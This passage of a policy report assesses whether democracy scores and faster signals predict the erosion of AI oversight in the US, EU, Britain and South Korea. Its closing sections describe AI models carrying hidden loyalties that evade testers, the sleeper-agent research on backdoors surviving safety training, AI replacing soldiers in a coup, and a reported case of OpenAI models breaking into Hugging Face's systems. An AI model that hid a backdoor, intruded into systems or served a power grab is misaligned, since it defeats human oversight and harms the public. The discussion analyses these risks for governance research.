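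The institute also depends on companies to let it examine their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, despite public promises a few months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic later let British and American testers examine new models before releasing them. In 2025, however, Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Nobody could fine Google for this, though sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking a safety pledge.

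Under voluntary access, companies may share more because the testers can't punish them, and engineers can discuss a problem without lawyers in the room. The arrangement works less well when a test could delay a profitable product. A developer racing to release a model has the strongest reason to refuse tests when they matter most, and the institute's large budget would not get it access then.

### The missing AI bill

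Before it won the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise that month in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would make the voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Such a law would have fixed most of the institute's legal weaknesses.

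The British government had published no such bill by the start of 2026. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. A dispute over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work also made any AI bill harder to pass. General laws such as the Online Safety Act can apply to AI products, but they don't oblige a developer to submit a new model for testing.

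American pressure could delay the bill further. Britain and the United States signed a technology partnership in September 2025, and the US suspended talks on it three months later in a wider trade dispute that included Britain's tax on digital services. A British minister who proposed binding rules for American developers would have to expect the same tactic. But the government has a large majority and could pass a bill quickly if a serious accident changed its mind.

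The most likely failure is therefore a gradual loss of access or focus while the budget stays adequate, which a forecaster who tracked only money and staff would miss.

### Does Britain's falling democracy score matter?

Nord and colleagues date Britain's autocratization to 2020, though it crossed V-Dem's threshold for the list only in the 2026 report. They attribute the decline mainly to lower scores for freedom of expression and the media, now at their lowest in decades, rather than to weaker checks by Parliament or the courts.

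Britain founded its institute, hired most of its specialists and gave it one of the world's largest testing budgets during the decline that V-Dem records, so the timing doesn't suggest that the decline has damaged AI oversight. The two developments probably had little to do with each other. Bright Line Watch's experts rate British democracy far above American democracy, so the listing doesn't mean the two countries' institutions are in similar condition.

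Freedom of expression could still matter indirectly. The institute's staff are civil servants, and its agreements with companies limit what they can disclose. If a minister suppressed a finding, the public would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower or a journalist, and a less free press would be less likely to expose it. The score is therefore worth watching, but for Britain the missing statute is the much bigger risk.

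### Martial law and the AI Basic Act in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. His military command banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Lawmakers climbed fences to get into the building, and all 190 who reached the chamber voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it.

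The Assembly impeached President Yoon on 14 December 2024. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act, with 260 of the 264 lawmakers present in favour. The next day it impeached the acting president. The government promulgated the law in January 2025, which is why some lists date it to that year. It took effect on 22 January 2026. By then the Constitutional Court had removed Yoon, and voters had elected his rival Lee Jae-myung.

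The Act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations have additional safety duties. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea whom the government can contact.

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the law. It can investigate companies and order them to correct a breach, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is less than a leading developer would spend on legal fees to respond to the ministry. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year. It planned to impose no fines before 22 January 2027 and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths. It had reason to be patient, because 98% of AI start-ups in a survey by the Startup Alliance,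 a Korean industry group, were unprepared for the law shortly before it took effect. But the grace period leaves South Korea with almost no enforcement record by which to judge the ministry.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute tests models and researches their risks. It opened in November 2024, a week before the martial law attempt, inside a government-funded electronics laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. Unlike the British institute, it has a basis in law, under the AI Basic Act, but it is smaller. I know of no published budget that would allow a precise comparison.

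### What the Korean crisis shows

South Korea's National Assembly showed that it could finish a law it already wanted during a constitutional crisis. Lawmakers had merged 19 bills and completed most of the committee work before Yoon declared martial law. Both main parties supported the law, partly because much of it promotes the AI industry. Its passage is therefore weak evidence that the will to regulate AI survives a constitutional crisis, because lawmakers didn't have to agree on unpopular new limits in the middle of the emergency.

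The law also passed because the attempt failed. If soldiers had kept lawmakers out, the Assembly could not have voted on it. Yoon might have issued AI rules himself, but nobody could have checked or amended them. The Assembly's ability to meet protected the legislation, and a national democracy score measures that ability only indirectly.

V-Dem's dates would have been little help to a forecaster. Its latest data put the end of South Korea's democratic decline in 2023, the year before the martial law attempt. But its March 2025 report still listed the country as autocratizing, three months after the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by a huge majority. Nord and colleagues now place South Korea on their watchlist for democratization. We can't infer from one case how most crises affect regulation, but this one shows that a forecaster who relies on the direction of a democracy score can misjudge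 the will to legislate.

The greater danger now is regulatory capture or a lack of interest in enforcement. The science ministry is responsible for both promoting and restraining AI. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, previously led AI research at LG, one of the country's main developers. His experience could make him a better regulator, but it also gives him close ties to companies he oversees. Lee's government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and in November 2025 it promised the US that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. If the ministry extends the grace period in January 2027, that would be an early sign that the government is putting these aims ahead of enforcement.

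| | Capacity | Will | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Strong legal powers, but only about 40 people in the safety unit | Mixed: model rules on schedule, high-risk rules postponed, no public case yet | Limited, because the Commission controls the AI Office and also negotiates trade |
| Britain | Strong testing staff and budget, but no right of access to models | Strong for testing, weak for binding rules | Weak in law, though the institute still publishes awkward findings |
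| South Korea | A national law, a small institute and very low fines | Strong for passing the law, untested for enforcing it | Weak, because the ministry also promotes the industry |

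## Have the indicators given warning so far, and what would warn earlier?

The five governments have gained and lost enough AI oversight since 2023 to compare the dates of those changes with the dates of the democracy scores. Each score describes a country on one date and is published on a later one. V-Dem says its scores for 2025 describe each country on 31 December of that year. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) says the annual report came out on 17 March 2026. The newest scores were therefore 11 weeks old on release, and they were the first to reflect anything that had happened since the start of 2025.

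### Score dates and oversight dates

| Overseer or state | Movement in the score | When the public could see it | Change in AI oversight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: FTC | Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025 | 17 March 2026 | Trump fired two commissioners in March 2025 | Lagged by a year |
| United States: testing centre | Same fall | 17 March 2026 | Director fired in April 2026, public reports halted by June | Led by weeks |
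| China | LDI stayed at about 0.04 | Every March | New rules on labels in September 2025 and ethics reviews in April 2026 | Missed the gains |
| European Union | V-Dem scores only the member countries | Seven members on the March 2026 list of autocratizers | High-risk rules postponed in July 2026, model rules enforceable in August | No score to test |
| Britain | Decline dated from 2020, LDI 0.69 in 2025 | First listed in March 2026 | Testing body founded in 2023, its remit narrowed in February 2025 | Missed the gain, lagged the narrowing |
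| South Korea | Decline now dated as ending in 2023 | Still listed in March 2025 | AI law passed in December 2024 | Pointed the wrong way |

The same American score came a year too late to warn about one overseer, but a few weeks before the changes at another, the testing centre. The centre's director lost the job at most about six weeks after the score was released. By 10 June, the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

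That lead may be a coincidence. Weak checks on a president make interference with any federal body more likely, but the score contained nothing specific to a small office in the Commerce Department. National security worries could have led to the same order in a country with a steady score.

V-Dem's warning about the FTC came late because it rates countries once a year, not because its ratings are noisy. Its range for the American LDI in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, far below the 2024 figure. Bright Line Watch's rating had already dropped from 67 to 55 by February 2025, just before the FTC dismissals and 14 months before the centre lost its director. A more frequent survey would have given the warning in time, but it would not have shown the forecaster which overseer was in danger.

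Capacity scores give no earlier warning, because they are either published just as slowly or were discontinued before any AI overseer existed. In a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators caution that the data cover "what has already occurred" and that readers often over-interpret current trends.

Five cases are too few to prove much about the index. China's score had almost no room to fall and the EU has no score, so the index could have given a warning in only three states, and it did so in at most one. If those three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the index's true success rate would run from about 1% to 91%. But the report chose them for their AI industries or AI laws, not at random. They are also not independent, because American policy influenced what Britain did.

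### Did anything else predict better?

Elections, court rulings, lobbying, trade pressure and AI accidents could all predict changes in oversight. The table compares them on the same cases.

| Predictor | Where it came before a change | Where it misled or came late |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | United States: Trump took office two months before firing the FTC commissioners | Britain: Labour won in July 2024 after promising an AI law, and none had followed by 2026 |
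| Court rulings | No clear case | United States: *Slaughter* came 15 months after the dismissals it allowed |
| Industry lobbying | EU: company heads asked for a pause four months before the Commission proposed one | United States: the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium that much of the industry wanted |
| Trade pressure | Britain: ministers delayed the AI bill partly to stay in line with Washington | EU: the rules that most affect American developers became enforceable on time |
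| AI incidents | United States: calls for new rules followed within weeks of an accident | United States: no federal law on frontier AI had followed by the midterms |

A change of government gives the most useful warning, because scheduled elections have known dates and forecasters can read the candidates' promises. But most new governments leave most regulators alone, so a forecaster who expected a loss after every election would raise many false alarms.

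Trade pressure is the only predictor on the list that appears in all three of the EU, Britain and South Korea. It seems to affect the will to act, through delayed bills and soft enforcement, much more than independence. It could not have predicted the American centre's silence, because the United States faced no tariff threats over its AI tests.

Incidents mostly predict attempts to strengthen oversight. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by 24 August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing models and to get a committee vote in September. An accident can therefore change the legislative agenda in about a month. Passing a law takes far longer, and the same accident could prompt a government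 to keep its test results secret.

This comparison makes all five predictors look better than they are, because it starts from known changes and looks back for something that came first. A fair test would list every tariff threat, lobbying letter and accident since 2023, including those that governments ignored, and count how many preceded a change.

### Signals that move in weeks or months

A better approach is to monitor the oversight institutions themselves. Most of the sources below cover the American centre, which has the most detailed public record of problems.

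| Signal | Public data source | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant leadership | The leadership pages of NIST, the centre's parent agency | An acting head may be excellent, or the vacancy may be planned |
| Staff turnover | The US personnel office's workforce data | The totals hide small offices, and juniors may have replaced experts |
| Budget requests and outturns | The president's budget, NIST's budget pages and the federal spending database | Money can rise while the work shrinks, as it did in Brazil's forests |
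| Gaps in publication | NIST's news and publications pages | Other documents can hide the gap, or secrecy may be justified |
| Missed legal deadlines | The EU's Official Journal and the Commission's list of national authorities | Lawmakers can move a deadline so that nobody misses it |
| Lost access to models | The safety reports that developers publish with new models | A company may omit a test that took place, or mention a trivial one |
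| Changed reporting lines | NIST's organisation chart and news reports | Informal changes stay off the chart, and a move may bring more influence |

Other governments have partial equivalents. British departments publish monthly staff figures, and the European Commission has to answer written questions from members of the European Parliament. Neither source routinely gives separate figures for AI testers, so someone would have to request them.

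Three American signals came in quick succession: the director's dismissal, the order to stop publishing and the next director's resignation. Anyone tracking them would have had all three by the end of July 2026, more than three months before the wire story carried by ABC News put them together.

Some of those signals, however, were themselves losses. By the definitions used here, a halt in publishing findings is a lost function, so noticing it is detection, which is useful but easier than forecasting. The only real forecast in the sequence would have been to see the firing in April and expect the halt, which came about two months later, and one such sequence does not establish a pattern.

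A publication gap is especially easy to misread. In July, while the centre's reports on leading models were on hold, its parent agency launched a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). On 24 November, the centre itself released draft guidance for measuring *uplift*, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task, with comments due by 22 February (NIST, 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term.

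A program that counted documents on NIST's website would have found no gap, because it would have included guidance on how to run a test. Such guidance does not tell the public how any model performed, so a forecaster should count only documents that name a model and report a result. By that measure the November draft does not end the gap, though it is evidence that the centre still has people who can do technical work.

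Unanswered letters from Congress are another quick signal, and researchers could track them by logging the date of each letter and reply. On 19 October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, demanded that the commerce and energy secretaries answer outstanding oversight requests (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Administrations of both parties often ignore requests from the minority party, so unanswered letters will be a stronger signal from January, when Democrats control the committee and can issue subpoenas.

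### How much should one signal change a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives the answer if the forecaster can estimate how often the signal appears before failures and how often it appears anyway. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an overseer has a 10% chance of losing a function within a year. Suppose too that a leadership vacancy of at least three months appears in 60% of the cases that end in failure and 20% of those that don't. After seeing a vacancy, the forecaster should estimate

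P(failure | vacancy) = (0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25%.

Out of 1,000 overseers, for example, 100 fail, and 60 of those had a vacancy. Of the 900 that don't fail, 180 also had one. So 60 of the 240 overseers with a vacancy fail, which is 25%, or two and a half times the overall rate of 10%. Three out of four alarms are still false.

The absence of a vacancy lowers the risk to 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or about 5%. If these rates were correct, using the signal would reduce the expected Brier score from 0.090 to 0.083. This improvement is small, and a forecaster would need hundreds of cases to distinguish it from luck.

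Signals from one office are rarely independent. An office without a director, for example, may publish less simply because nobody can approve the reports. A second signal with the same rates as the first would raise the probability from 25% to 50% if the two were independent. But suppose that, among overseers with a vacancy, a publication gap appears in 90% of those that fail and 75% of those that don't. The gap then raises the estimate only from 25% to about 29%. Someone who treated the American centre's firing, silence, resignation and new reporting line as four separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

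The hardest part is finding how often a warning sign is actually followed by erosion. AI overseers have too short a history, so researchers would have to use the records of older regulators. They could take a few hundred agencies, record every vacancy of three months or more, and check what happened to each agency over the next year. They would need to include agencies that nobody wrote about because nothing went wrong.

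### Three questions to forecast

These questions are narrow enough for an outsider to settle. The first is about an overseer's independence, and the other two are about a government's willingness to enforce its rules.

1. **Independence, United States.** Will CAISSI or its successor publish a result for a leading American model between 1 January and 30 June 2027? *Yes* requires a document on a US government website that names a model from a company based in the United States, first released after 1 June 2026, and states at least one result of the centre's own tests. Guidance on methods, leaks and documents that only Congress releases don't count.
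2. **Will, European Union.** Will the European Commission go beyond asking questions before 2 August 2027? *Yes* requires a Commission press release or a notice in the Official Journal announcing formal proceedings, an order or a fine against the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act. Requests for information don't count, nor do cases under other laws.
3. **Will, South Korea.** Will the government extend the grace period for fines under the AI Basic Act by 31 March 2027? *Yes* requires a law, a decree or an official notice from the science ministry that puts off fines to a date after 22 January 2027. If the ministry simply imposes no fines and announces nothing, the answer is *No*.

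The first question excludes foreign models because a report criticising a Chinese rival would do the White House little harm. A *No* on the second would not by itself prove a loss of will, since the one-year test also requires public evidence of breaches. The third does not count silence, to avoid a long argument about what the ministry privately intended.

Forecasters could also use the questions to test the indicators. For each question, they could write down one probability based only on democracy scores and another that also uses the fast signals, then compare the Brier scores. Three questions would be too few to show whether the fast signals improve forecasts, but thirty, spread over several countries and years, might begin to show it.

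### Why AI could break the old patterns

Forecasts based on past cases assume that institutions will keep failing in roughly the same ways. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the causes of political instability had shifted even without advanced AI. Three recent works describe how AI could shift them further, and each change they describe would affect the indicators differently.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the state without a coup or an AI revolt. Governments serve citizens partly because voters can remove them and partly because they need citizens as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of that work, governments will need citizens less. Companies that no longer depend on workers could then use their profits to influence the rules. Elections and courts might formally survive while the reasons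 to respect them weaken.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a post on an online forum, applies a similar argument to surveillance, labour and the military. It cites a Carnegie index that found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries by 2019. The post calls its military argument the most speculative, and acknowledges that researchers have no single accepted theory of which developments caused democracy. This is a serious weakness, because we can't estimate how much democracy would erode once rulers no longer need workers and soldiers without knowing how much it depends on that need.

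The closest historical parallel is a state funded by oil. Many such states can ignore their citizens because they barely tax them. But Norway is rich in oil and has the third-highest score in the world on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI). It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters and that a country could prepare. Voters could also tax AI profits or spread the ownership of AI companies while they still have the power to do so.

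By this argument, a useful indicator for AI oversight would be the share of government revenue that comes from a few AI companies, which no democracy index includes. A finance ministry that relied on those companies would have a strong motive to keep inspectors away from them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a much faster danger. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. AI could remove that need in three ways. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. A small group could have sole access to the systems that are best at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

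When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon in April 2025, it credited the quick end of martial law partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines used in place of those soldiers and police might carry out such orders fully, which would remove that check.

There is no case of an AI-enabled coup to study. There is some laboratory evidence for secret loyalties. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic showed that a model trained to misbehave on a hidden cue could keep doing so after standard safety training. They trained in the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that it can be hidden, not that anyone has hidden a loyalty in a real product. The wider argument also faces several objections. Armies adopt new equipment slowly, physical force still needs fuel and repairs, and competition between developers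 makes sole access hard to keep. The paper's proposed defences include audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to powerful systems.

A yearly index would give almost no warning of a coup aided by AI, because the score might stay high until the coup and fall only in the next year's release. Earlier warning would come from procurement contracts, records of who can give orders to military AI, and whether outside testers are allowed to examine the models that governments use.

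*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), by the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, argues that ordinary use of AI systems erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making, and isolates people from colleagues they would otherwise argue with and learn from. Courts, universities and newspapers depend on that expertise, deliberation and contact to correct their mistakes and keep the public's trust. Inspectors at an AI oversight body who let a model summarise every company's safety framework may likewise lose the ability to notice when a framework is misleading.

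Their essay relies more on reasoning and examples than on measurement, and its title overstates what they can show. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, cite a 2024 survey in which 64% of American federal employees reported using AI at least several times a week. With use this common, researchers could test the theory by comparing error rates and staff skills in offices that adopted AI early with those in offices that adopted it late. People also run institutions badly without AI, as Brazil's backlog of environmental fines shows.

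### Could AI make oversight stronger?

AI might help overseers most with their greatest weakness, which is how few skilled people they can hire. With good tools, the EU's small safety unit could search thousands of pages of company documents for contradictions, rerun a developer's tests and compare incident reports across countries. The AI forecasters that found events the Metaculus crowd had missed did similar work. The same programs could check budget documents, leadership pages and developers' safety reports every week and flag changes for a person to investigate.

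George and Klaus give the example of Engaged California, a state public consultation programme that collects residents' views and uses Claude and other AI tools to make sense of them. An AI overseer could use the same method on comments about draft rules, so that a well-staffed company's 80-page submission does not drown out everyone else's. The results for the public have been modest so far. In a 2025 survey of Californians that they describe, only 4% said AI had significantly improved their access to government services.

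Overseers would also need AI tools, and the best models come from the companies they oversee. A company could learn what its inspectors were looking for from the questions they put to its model. An overseer could reduce this risk by running open models on its own computers and checking important findings with products from competing suppliers, but both cost money and require the skilled staff that AI was meant to replace.

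If the tools do work, staff numbers will become a less reliable measure of an overseer's capacity. The loss of a third of an overseer's staff counts here as lost capacity because fewer testers have so far meant fewer tests. But an office of 20 people with good AI tools might examine more models than an office of 40 does today. While staff numbers still reflect capacity, forecasters should start recording how many models an overseer tests, how long before release it sees them and how often a person checks the AI's conclusions.
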